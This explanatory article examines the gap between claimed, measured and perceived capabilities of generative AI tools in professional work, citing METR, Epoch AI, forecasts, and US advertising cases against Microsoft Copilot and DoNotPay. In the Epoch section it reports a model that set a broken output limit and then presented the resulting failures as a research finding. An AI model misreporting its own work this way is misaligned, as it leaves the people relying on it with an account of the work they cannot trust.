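# AI hype and the gap between claimed and actual capabilities of generative tools in professional work

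## Claimed, measured and perceived capability

A generative tool is software that produces text, code, images or finished documents from a person's instructions. Most run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Companies have sold these tools to lawyers, programmers, accountants and other professionals since late 2022, often with hype (public statements that raise expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports). Claimed capability is what a seller states or implies, in an advertisement or demonstration, that a tool can do. Measured capability is what the tool does on a stated task, under stated conditions, on a stated date. Perceived capability is what a user believes the tool can do. The three often differ, and professionals decide how closely to check a tool's output based on its perceived capability.

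### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually among the more probable, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. After "this agreement ends on 31", "December" gets a high probability and "banana" almost none. Developers train the model by having it predict the next token in vast amounts of existing text and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce the error. They then make it a usable assistant through a second round of training, which rewards answers that people rate highly and, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, answers that pass an automatic check.

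A language model predicts likely text, and a false sentence can be likely if it closely resembles true ones. The model can also produce a plausible continuation when its training gave it no relevant information. A request for a precedent on an obscure point of law can therefore yield a correctly formatted case name, court, year and page number for a case that no court ever decided. Such output is usually called "hallucination", a term some researchers dislike because it suggests a mind. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced one cause. They found circuits inside Claude that make it decline questions by default and that shut off when it has enough information to answer. Sometimes a familiar name shuts them off even though the model has hardly any information about the person, and the model then invents a plausible answer.

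Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact, and that users may mistake this fluency for reliability. A law firm partner who spots a trainee's weak memo by its clumsy sentences has no such clue when a model fabricates content in fluent prose.

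### Uneven ability

Models' abilities are also uneven in ways that people find hard to predict, which researchers call jaggedness. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in phrasing, length or formatting can determine whether the model succeeds. Gans cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

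An average score can hide large differences between subjects. Suppose a tool answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly. It might get 99 per cent right in each of five areas of law and 45 per cent in a sixth, so a lawyer who works only in the sixth would get wrong answers more than half the time. Gans argues that a high average does little for users who cannot tell in which areas the tool is reliable. Performance can also vary for reasons other than subject. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects cases in which larger models did worse than smaller ones, accuracy fell as the model spent more computation on a problem, or performance collapsed once problems passed a certain complexity.

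People misjudge what AI can do partly because they judge it as they would a person. It is safe to assume that a person who can draft a merger agreement can also keep track of which draft is the latest. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) hypothesises that this inference fails for AI because models lack some of the processes behind human performance, including metacognition, the monitoring of one's own work that lets a person notice an error and recover. A more mundane explanation is how models are trained. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. This method works well where software can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in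 choosing a research direction.

Neither account predicts where a particular product will fail. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates the cause in a small-scale case, a network trained on an artificial task with two known layers, the second of which depends on the first. Learning the second layer gave the network only a patchy grasp of the first, and the gaps explained some but not all of its later failures. Researchers rarely know what the layers are in a large commercial model.

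### From chat assistants to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat assistant, on 30 November 2022. Users typed a question, read the reply and copied out whatever seemed useful. Two weeks earlier, Meta had released Galactica, a model for scientific knowledge, with a warning that its output might be unreliable, and withdrew it after two days over offensive and inaccurate content. During 2023, companies added assistants to software that professionals already used. Microsoft built one into Word, Excel and Outlook, and Google built one into Docs and Gmail. Coding assistants, which had started by completing lines of code, began to answer questions about whole files.

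Agents came next, first as experiments and then, from about 2025, as ordinary products. An agent uses other software to carry out a task of many steps with little human input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software. Agents changed the work of checking because the user receives a finished product after a long series of steps that nobody watched, whereas a chat user sees every answer.

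As of December 2026, the strongest tools on public sale run on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They write and repair large programs, work through long research and data tasks, produce finished documents and websites, and have helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The best-known measure of AI capability is the "50% time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI completes with 50 per cent probability. METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the update's main result, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can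 finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In the same update, the models fell short on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that the models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar division in its own office. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that it gave six models 11 tasks taken from its staff's daily work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the output of the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on which Epoch would judge an employee. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the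 limit on output length so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models under test. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on all 11 tasks if a human had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newest models, and again none met the employee standard. Most offices would still find a draft that is two-thirds right useful, provided somebody can identify the parts that need fixing.

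The kind of error these tools make changed during 2026. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed false statements, and simple errors that derail long projects, among the main weaknesses. In November, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had Claude Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of 35 major works. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found no major factual errors after cross-checking. But the first version was dull and the second childish, and the model flagged neither fault unprompted. This is one enthusiast's trial of one product, but it fits the METR and Epoch results. It also suggests that fact-checking will catch a smaller share of the problems than it used to.

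### A worked example

Suppose a company advertises that its contract-review tool finds 98 of every 100 problem clauses. On the contracts that one law firm handles, the tool finds 85. A lawyer at the firm, who has read the advertisement and knocked a little off it, believes that the tool finds 95. (The company, the firm and the figures are invented.) Two differences matter:

- claimed minus measured: 98 − 85 = 13 clauses
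- perceived minus measured: 95 − 85 = 10 clauses

The 13-point gap between claimed and measured capability is a matter for the seller and its customers, or a regulator. The 10-point perception gap determines whether the lawyer checks enough. Suppose a batch of contracts contains 100 problem clauses, and each one missed costs the client $250 on average. A second full reading would catch whatever the tool missed and would cost $2,000 of the lawyer's time. She expects five misses, worth $1,250, so she skips the second reading. The tool has in fact missed 15, worth $3,750, so the reading would have been worth its cost. The break-even point is eight misses, so she will skip the reading whenever she believes the tool caught more than 92 clauses, whatever the true number is.

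The advertisement affects what she does only through what she believes about the tool. If the seller corrected its claim to 85 and she never heard about it, the gap between claimed and measured capability would close, but she would check as little as before. A colleague who ignored the advertising, tested the tool on old contracts and measured 85 would do the second reading, even with the inflated claim still on the seller's website.

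People's beliefs about what a tool can do only partly explain how they use it. Trust is an attitude towards a tool, while reliance is the act of using its output or handing over a task. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that trust and reliance do not always rise and fall together, because people also rely on a tool to save time or reduce their workload. A lawyer may distrust the tool but still send out its list of clauses because the deal closes in the morning, or trust it completely but reread everything because the firm's insurer insists. Earlier research that Ibrahim and colleagues summarise explains reliance by three judgments: how likely the tool is to be right, how likely the user is to be right without it, and what harm an error would do. The perception gap concerns the first judgment. Researchers use "overreliance" for accepting wrong output or delegating a task that the tool cannot do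 well enough, and "underreliance" for rejecting good output or refusing to use a capable tool.

### Task, user, version and date

The figure of 85 in the example applies only to that firm's contracts. The same tool might find 97 clauses in standard leases and 60 in shipping contracts. The figure also leaves out false alarms, so a tool that found 85 real problems but also flagged 300 harmless clauses would get the same score.

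Results from real tests also depend heavily on the choice of task. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 existing models on a revised set of tasks, and the estimates moved somewhat, though generally within the earlier margins of error. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

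Work inside a company is a harder test for AI agents than a benchmark. OpenAI published figures on its own researchers in the week of METR's update, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 per cent success rate the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. Critics dispute these multiples, which rest on converting a general index score into hours. The claim that horizons are shorter inside companies is easier to accept, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a checkable end. Many readers had taken METR's chart to describe work in general, and the journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR staff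 member complaining of people "reading too much into the graph".

A statement about what a tool can do should also specify who is using it. Mollick got a good website from Fable 5.2 because he could tell that the early versions were bad and said so. Someone with less feeling for poetry might have accepted the first one. Gans cites a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised average productivity but helped some workers far more than others.

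A capability figure soon misleads without the tool's version and the date of the test. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models for the same programming problem. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture to video, and counts a project as automated when human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent automated 2.5 per cent of the projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent and puts the interval at about eight months. The newer models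 also ran in better agent software, so the version has to identify the whole product, not just the model.

Sellers seldom attach such conditions to their broadest claims. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "handling the most demanding professional work with unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment". Epoch's 65 per cent seems at odds with this claim, but the gap can't be calculated because the claim doesn't specify a task or a pass mark.

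Both differences can also be negative. Suppose the contract tool's next version finds 97 clauses, the seller's brochure still lists the old figure of 90, and the lawyer, who was embarrassed by an early version, believes it finds only 70. Claimed minus measured is now −7, and perceived minus measured is −27. The lawyer underestimates the tool, so she pays $2,000 for a second reading that saves the client $750.

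Specialists also underestimate AI capabilities. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. The estimate was very rough, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, but by early March Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November METR's figure, on a revised set of tasks, was about a working week. Forecasting future models is harder than judging an existing one, but a professional who last tried a tool in January could underestimate its current capabilities in much the same way.

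## What makes a statement about AI hype

Cotra's January forecast was wrong, but few people would call it hype, because it was too low and gave a number and a date by which others could judge it. Scholars disagree about what makes a statement hype. Some look at whether it is false, others at its wording or at the money and effort it attracts, so a statement can be hype by one definition and not by another.

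### Misrepresentation, vocabulary and expectations

The most familiar definition treats hype as misrepresentation. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes the philosopher Adriana Placani, who defines it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna similarly argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is itself a marketing label for ordinary automation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) describes two forms of hype that Bender has identified. In one, a company uses the benefits of a narrow tool, such as text-to-speech software, to justify building a general-purpose system. The other makes claims with no basis in reality, as when a former Google executive said that the company was "creating God".

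Anyone with a measurement can apply this definition. If a vendor advertises that its tool will find 98 problem clauses and it finds 85, the advertisement misrepresents the tool. A forecast is harder to judge because there is nothing yet to measure. Bender and Hanna also start from the view that these systems do not understand anything. Someone who shares that view will object to "the model reasoned through the contract" even if the model found every problem clause, and no performance test can settle that disagreement.

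LaCroix and colleagues trace much of the hype to vocabulary. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technical term in a way that evokes its everyday meaning while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. In everyday speech, an agent is someone who deliberates, forms intentions and can bear responsibility, whereas an AI agent is typically a program that repeatedly generates text and calls other software until it meets a stopping condition. Google tells customers that its agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory". A buyer may picture a colleague, and if the agent then deletes the wrong files, the seller can say that "agent" was meant only in the technical sense. The habit is as old as the field. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop, and in the 1970s Drew McDermott complained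 about programmers who gave pieces of code names like UNDERSTAND.

The definition requires only that the audience will foreseeably misread the term, not that anyone intends to deceive, so it covers statements that are true in their technical sense. But it may be too broad. Every science gives narrow meanings to everyday words, as LaCroix and colleagues accept, and almost any product page that mentions an agent would meet the definition. They also argue that "agentic" systems are mostly old architectures under a new name. Even if they are right, the age of an architecture is a poor guide to what a system can do, and METR's estimates rose from hours to about a working week during 2026. The word "agent" still misleads people about responsibility, but it exaggerates the software's abilities less than it used to.

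A third approach comes from the sociology of expectations, a field that Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente surveyed in 2006. Its researchers study the effects of statements about the future, for example how they attract money, recruit people and coordinate their work. Van Lente described how a promise turns into a requirement once enough people accept it, because engineers then have to deliver it and rivals fear being left behind. The usual example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, which chip makers adopted as a timetable.

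In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive recalled that when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, he noticed that more computation and data made them better at all kinds of tasks. He and his colleagues forecast that this would continue up to $10 billion. Investors who believed such forecasts paid for the computation needed to test them. Their funding helps explain how a claim with thin support can come true, but it does not show in advance which claims will, because money cannot make an unworkable idea work. A claim that comes true in two years also does not help a lawyer who is checking a contract today.

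The definition of hype used so far to judge a single statement (raising expectations beyond what the evidence at the time supports) combines parts of all three. The vocabulary matters because it affects what people expect. A later success may show that critics were wrong about the technology, but it does not improve the evidence the speaker had at the time.

### Lies, puffery, forecasts and AI washing

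A seller who knows that the contract-review tool finds 85 clauses but advertises 98 is lying. A claim can also be hype when the person making it believes it, as many people who spread hype do. "The smartest colleague you'll ever have" is puffery, a boast so vague that advertising law generally does not treat it as a statement of fact. It can still be hype if it leads buyers to expect more from the tool.

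"We think there is a 70 per cent chance that it will find 98 by next December" is a forecast, and it is honest if the seller believes it and has reasons for it. It specifies an outcome, a date and a degree of confidence, so it can turn out wrong and people can score the forecaster's record. It becomes hype when somebody repeats it without the odds. AI washing is narrower than hype because it concerns advertising. A company might sell a keyword search as AI or overstate what its AI can do, and regulators have taken action over such claims.

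### Do AI markets produce overclaiming?

Critics often argue that the market for AI encourages exaggeration, no matter who runs the companies. They reason that sellers gain when buyers expect a lot, that buyers cannot easily test a tool before paying for it, and that journalists and investors repeat the sellers' claims. Each premise has some merit but is open to dispute.

Sellers gain from hype in the short run. LaCroix and colleagues point out that evocative language helps companies stand out in a crowded market and suggest growth to investors. They also cite Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and concluded that companies may benefit from marketing to them. The best counterargument is that exaggeration damages a seller's reputation. A customer paying $20 a month can cancel, and Meta withdrew Galactica within two days of its release.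 But concern for reputation restrains sellers most when customers notice the failure and blame the seller. A lawyer may never learn that the tool missed a clause, and a start-up that needs funding this spring may care little about renewals next year.

A free trial can show a law firm how well a tool works on old contracts before it signs anything, but only if somebody first marks the problem clauses in a large enough set of contracts from the kind of work the firm does. A small test can make a tool look better than it is. If misses are independent of one another, a tool that catches 85 per cent of problem clauses has about a one-in-five chance of finding all of them in a test of ten (0.85^10 ≈ 0.197), but only about a one-in-3,400 chance in a test of 50. Trials can also make a tool look worse than it is if the free version lags behind the paid one. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued in February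 2026 that free versions of AI tools were more than a year behind.

*Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) analysed 55 education-related articles from *The Globe and Mail* and *The Economist*, published up to May 2023. The overwhelming scope of AI's capabilities was a theme in 27 of them. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024 and found that the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Investors can check industry claims by demanding internal figures that customers never see, and newspapers print a great deal of criticism. Pedersen found fear, vulnerability or existential risk in 19 of the 55 articles. But fear does little to correct exaggeration, because an article about the dangers of an all-powerful machine assumes that the machine is all-powerful.

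AI companies have an incentive to overclaim, which is a reason to expect exaggeration on average but cannot show that a particular claim is false. The companies also see their new models before anyone else does, and some of their boldest claims have come true, so a buyer who discounts every claim equally will sometimes underestimate the product.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people assume that exaggeration corrects itself. The best-known version of this idea is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) describes the cycle in detail. A "technology trigger" attracts attention, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when people use the product, then recover along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity".

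There is only weak evidence that real technologies follow the cycle. Truong cites a study of 151 emerging technologies, most of which followed the general pattern, but notes that generative AI was not among them and that few studies have systematically tested the model with real-time data. The stages can last for years or for weeks, so almost any rise and fall in enthusiasm can be made to fit afterwards. Truong tracks the sentiment of tweets about generative AI, which can show whether people became less enthusiastic, but judging whether their expectations were inflated also requires measuring what the tools could do at the time. The curve is a particularly poor fit for a product that changes every few months, because a user who was disappointed by a 2023 chatbot and impressed by a 2026 agent may have judged both correctly.

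### The forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code

On 10 March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90 per cent of the code, and "I think we'll be there in three to six months" (between June and September 2025). He said only that AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. Earlier in the conversation, he had expressed "70 or 80 percent" confidence in a broader forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years.

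Fortune (2025) soon dropped some of the hedges. Its article quoted the "may", but the caption under Amodei's photograph reported him as saying that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. The article also changed "the code" to "all the code produced", although Amodei had not said whose code he meant.

If he meant all the code in the world, the forecast failed. In mid-2026, long after the deadline, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code accounted for 4.5 per cent of public contributions on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This figure covers only one company's tool and excludes private code, so the share for all AI was certainly higher, but nothing suggests it was near 90 per cent.

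The forecast did better inside Anthropic, where the published figures need some care:

- Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products was in the low single digits, as The Decoder reports.
- In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the share across the company at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026).
- For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of more than 80 per cent for production code. Its leadership estimated more than 90 per cent with scripts and experimental code included.
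- For September 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of more than 90 per cent of its code contributions.

The September figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to prepare for selling shares to the public. US law makes a company liable for material misstatements in such a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than a social media post. But it describes one AI company's code a year after the forecast's deadline, and Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that Anthropic did not define a contribution. According to the same filing, each engineer's daily code was more than 45 times the 2024 volume. A quarter earlier, Anthropic's figure had been eight times. Without a definition, outsiders can't tell whether output jumped or the company counted differently.

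Amodei was right about the direction of the change and, at his own company, roughly right about its size. His deadline was the weak part, because a share in the low single digits a few weeks earlier was thin public evidence for 90 per cent by September, though he may have had better evidence in private. Critics who treated the whole idea as absurd were also wrong, and if they were thinking of companies like Anthropic, they were further off than he was.

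### Matt Shumer's essay

Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing tools. His February 2026 essay reportedly drew more than 80 million views. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the version that Fortune published, compares the moment with February 2020, just before Covid changed everyday life. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. He predicted that law, finance, medicine and other professions would change in the same way, within one to five years by the estimates of people building the systems. He advised readers to pay for the best models and spend an hour a day trying them out.

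The essay mixes several kinds of statement. Shumer's account of his own work is testimony. Measurements from around that time give it some support, since METR put the 50 per cent time horizon of one of the models he recommended at about 12 hours. But a model with that horizon is expected to fail about half the time on tasks of that length, so "usually perfect" is a much stronger claim than the measurement supports. His advice to try the tools on real work was sensible, and he was right that many people were judging AI by old or free versions.

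Shumer had much less evidence for his claims about other professions. Unlike a legal strategy, software can often be tested automatically. He also wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, it would almost certainly do it "near perfectly" in six months. That deadline passed in August. In Epoch AI's tests later in the year, newer models still fell short of what Epoch would accept from an employee. This prediction is the clearest case of hype in the essay because Shumer saw a trend in a few kinds of work and extended it to every kind with near certainty.

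Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer's essay in *Something big is happening in AI*, which borrowed his title. They agreed that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Other critics pointed out that Shumer sells AI products and had once announced a "top open-source model" that did not fit that description. His record and interests are good reasons to check his claims, but they do not prove the claims false.

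### Criti-hype, the AI effect and mathematics

Critics can spread hype too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts sellers' claims about what a technology can do but presents the promised benefits as dangers. An article warning that AI is about to make every lawyer redundant assumes the same level of ability as a brochure offering to replace a firm's lawyers. Sellers sometimes make both kinds of claim. Shumer's essay, for example, cites Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Vinsel's term is easy to misuse, because a warning that flatters the companies may still be correct, and it has to be checked against the evidence for the capability.

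The opposite mistake is often due to the "AI effect", the tendency to stop regarding an achievement as intelligent once a machine has managed it. Chess was long a standard test of machine intelligence, but after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people dismissed its play as mere calculation. They had a point, since Deep Blue showed that a machine could win at chess without being able to do much else. But people go wrong when they discount every success this way and conclude that AI has never achieved anything difficult. A client mainly needs to know how many clauses a contract review tool misses, whether or not the task takes intelligence.

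Mathematics is the clearest recent case of underestimation. In October 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, a study of language models on school-level word problems. Adding a sentence that looked relevant but did not affect the answer cut some models' accuracy by up to 65 per cent. The researchers suggested that current models could not reason logically and were imitating steps from their training data. This was a reasonable reading of the models they had tested, but others have made the same point about the technology as a whole. In 2026, Leach wrote that AI models copy rather than learn or understand, and that they mirror existing knowledge without producing any.

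On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes such proofs.

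A solution to an open problem is new knowledge, so the claim that these systems can only reproduce what people already know is false. This holds even if the model recombined known techniques, as much human mathematics does. But the results don't show that the model can reliably solve open problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it posted results on roughly one in eleven.

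## Advertised performance and the evidence behind it

Buyers of office software can seldom check an advertisement the way mathematicians can check OpenAI's published proofs. A company that advertises that its assistant makes people 29 per cent faster usually keeps whatever evidence it has in its own files. Advertising law deals with this by requiring advertisers to hold evidence, called substantiation, before they make a factual claim. A seller without it breaks the rule even if the claim later turns out to be true.

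In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, applies a similar test. Its decisions are not legally binding, but Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that regulators and claimants' lawyers refer to them.

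### How a review works

A reviewer first works out what the advertisement claims. An express claim is stated outright, while an implied claim is a message that a reasonable reader would take from the whole advertisement. Sellers are responsible for both, including messages they did not intend, and a literally true statement can still mislead in context. For example, if a company advertises that its contract-review tool finds 98 of every 100 problem clauses, that number is an express claim. A law firm would also reasonably assume that the tool does about as well on the kinds of contract it handles, which is an implied claim.

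The reviewer then asks what evidence would give the seller a "reasonable basis" for each claim. The answer depends on the type of product and claim, how easily the seller could test it, what harm a false claim would do and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. Exact claims need equally exact evidence, so to support the figure of 98, the seller would need a test rather than a survey of satisfied customers. Lawyers would have to mark the problem clauses in a large and varied set of contracts, and the tool would then have to find them under conditions like a customer's.

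Finally, the reviewer compares this with the evidence the seller held. If the company had tested only standard leases, it could still advertise 98 per cent for standard leases, but it would have to state that condition where readers would notice it. A footnote could not correct a headline that promised 98 per cent on every contract. Sales staff could not correct it later either, because NAD holds that later explanations do not cure a misleading claim. NAD takes account of a professional audience's expertise, but it holds that businesses are also entitled to accurate advertising.

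### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft launched Copilot for business customers in November 2023. The assistant works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and in Business Chat, a chatbot that can draw on a company's own files. The National Advertising Division (NAD) reviewed the claims on Microsoft's website on its own initiative and closed the case on 30 May 2025. NAD's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) lists the evidence Microsoft submitted, including demonstrations, support pages, internal data on complaints and failures, and productivity studies.

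Microsoft's claims about handling documents were the best supported. It had advertised that Copilot could "synthesize and summarize large amounts of data" and draft new content. NAD found the express claims supported after demonstrations in which Copilot summarised and compared large documents, wrote emails and agendas, and outlined a presentation. Demonstrations are good evidence that a product can do a task, but they cannot show how often it does the task well, and the decision contains no assessment of how accurate the summaries were.

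NAD also found that the advertising implied Copilot worked with all of a user's files without important limits. Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to 3,000. Microsoft gave these limits on support pages, but the advertising did not link to them. Microsoft argued that the limits hardly mattered in practice, because few customers had complained and its records from a typical working week contained very few requests that failed or returned incomplete results because a file was too big. NAD accepted this and did not ask for a change. The records are fair evidence of how people used Copilot, though they would not include anyone who had already learned to avoid long files.

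Microsoft used the name Copilot for products with different abilities. Copilot in Word could create a document and Copilot in PowerPoint could create slides, but Copilot in Business Chat could only write text, which the user then had to copy into Word or PowerPoint. Microsoft nevertheless advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" and Business Chat as helping "in the flow of work". The National Advertising Division (NAD) took these phrases to mean that work would pass between the programs with few manual steps. It concluded that, because the products shared a name, customers "would not necessarily understand the differences", and it recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose what Business Chat could not do.

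This conclusion rests on NAD's own reading of the advertising. Microsoft's limited customer feedback contained no sign of confusion, and the decision cites no survey of how buyers understood the name. NAD's rules allow it to rely on its own judgment when it lacks reliable evidence of what consumers perceive. The decision therefore establishes that the name and wording could reasonably mislead buyers, not that they did. Experiments would be needed to find out how product names affect users.

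#### Why the productivity survey was not enough

Microsoft also advertised that "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive". The three figures are for people who had used Copilot for three to six weeks, seven to ten weeks, and longer, respectively. All three come from a survey in which 885 business users rated their agreement with statements about Copilot's benefits on a five-point scale. NAD objected that Microsoft had used answers about perceived productivity to support a claim about actual productivity, though it did not dispute the percentages.

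Microsoft could defend the claim by pointing to the word "say", which presents the numbers as users' opinions. NAD held that the exact percentages and time periods still made the claim objective. It also thought the answers could be biased, because people know Copilot is supposed to make them productive. Microsoft replied that users must perceive a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. This may well be true, and a perceived benefit can explain why people keep using a tool, but it doesn't show that they get more done. In some timed trials, people felt faster while working more slowly.

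The rise from 67 to 75 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks. People who found Copilot useless may have stopped using it before the tenth week, raising the average among those who remained even if nobody's opinion had changed. To support an objective claim, Microsoft could have assigned Copilot to some employees at random, given everyone the same work, and measured the time taken and the quality of the results. NAD left it the easier option of keeping the claim and disclosing its basis.

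During the inquiry, Microsoft permanently withdrew five other claims, including "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster", "Writing a first draft 43% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112 to 457 per cent over three years. Microsoft told NAD it had removed them in the ordinary course of business. NAD did not judge their merits, so its decision is not evidence for or against them.

In its reply, Microsoft welcomed the finding that "robust and objective evidence" supported its claims about what Copilot does. It disagreed with NAD about the phrasing and the implied claims but agreed to follow the recommendations. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025), the announcement by NAD's parent organisation, led with the claims Microsoft had supported. The decision is best read as a mixed result, because Copilot largely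 did what Microsoft had demonstrated, but Microsoft had described its benefits more precisely than the evidence allowed.

### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

Unlike NAD, the FTC can impose binding orders. It files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a lower standard than proof. DoNotPay, Workado and Air AI, which sold AI tools for professional tasks, all settled, so no court or administrative judge decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

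DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, collects advertisements from 2023. The company promised "ironclad" demand letters and documents tailored to the customer's needs, and offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only an email address. It also displayed a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, about how closely the robot's work resembled that of human lawyers. According to the FTC, the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their writing.

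The FTC's central allegation was that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer. It also alleged that employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so. The service combined a language model, chatbot software and a connection to ChatGPT, and none of them had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law. A customer who wanted to sue for assault had to supply only a "short phrase" about the incident. The service then produced a half-page letter with that phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

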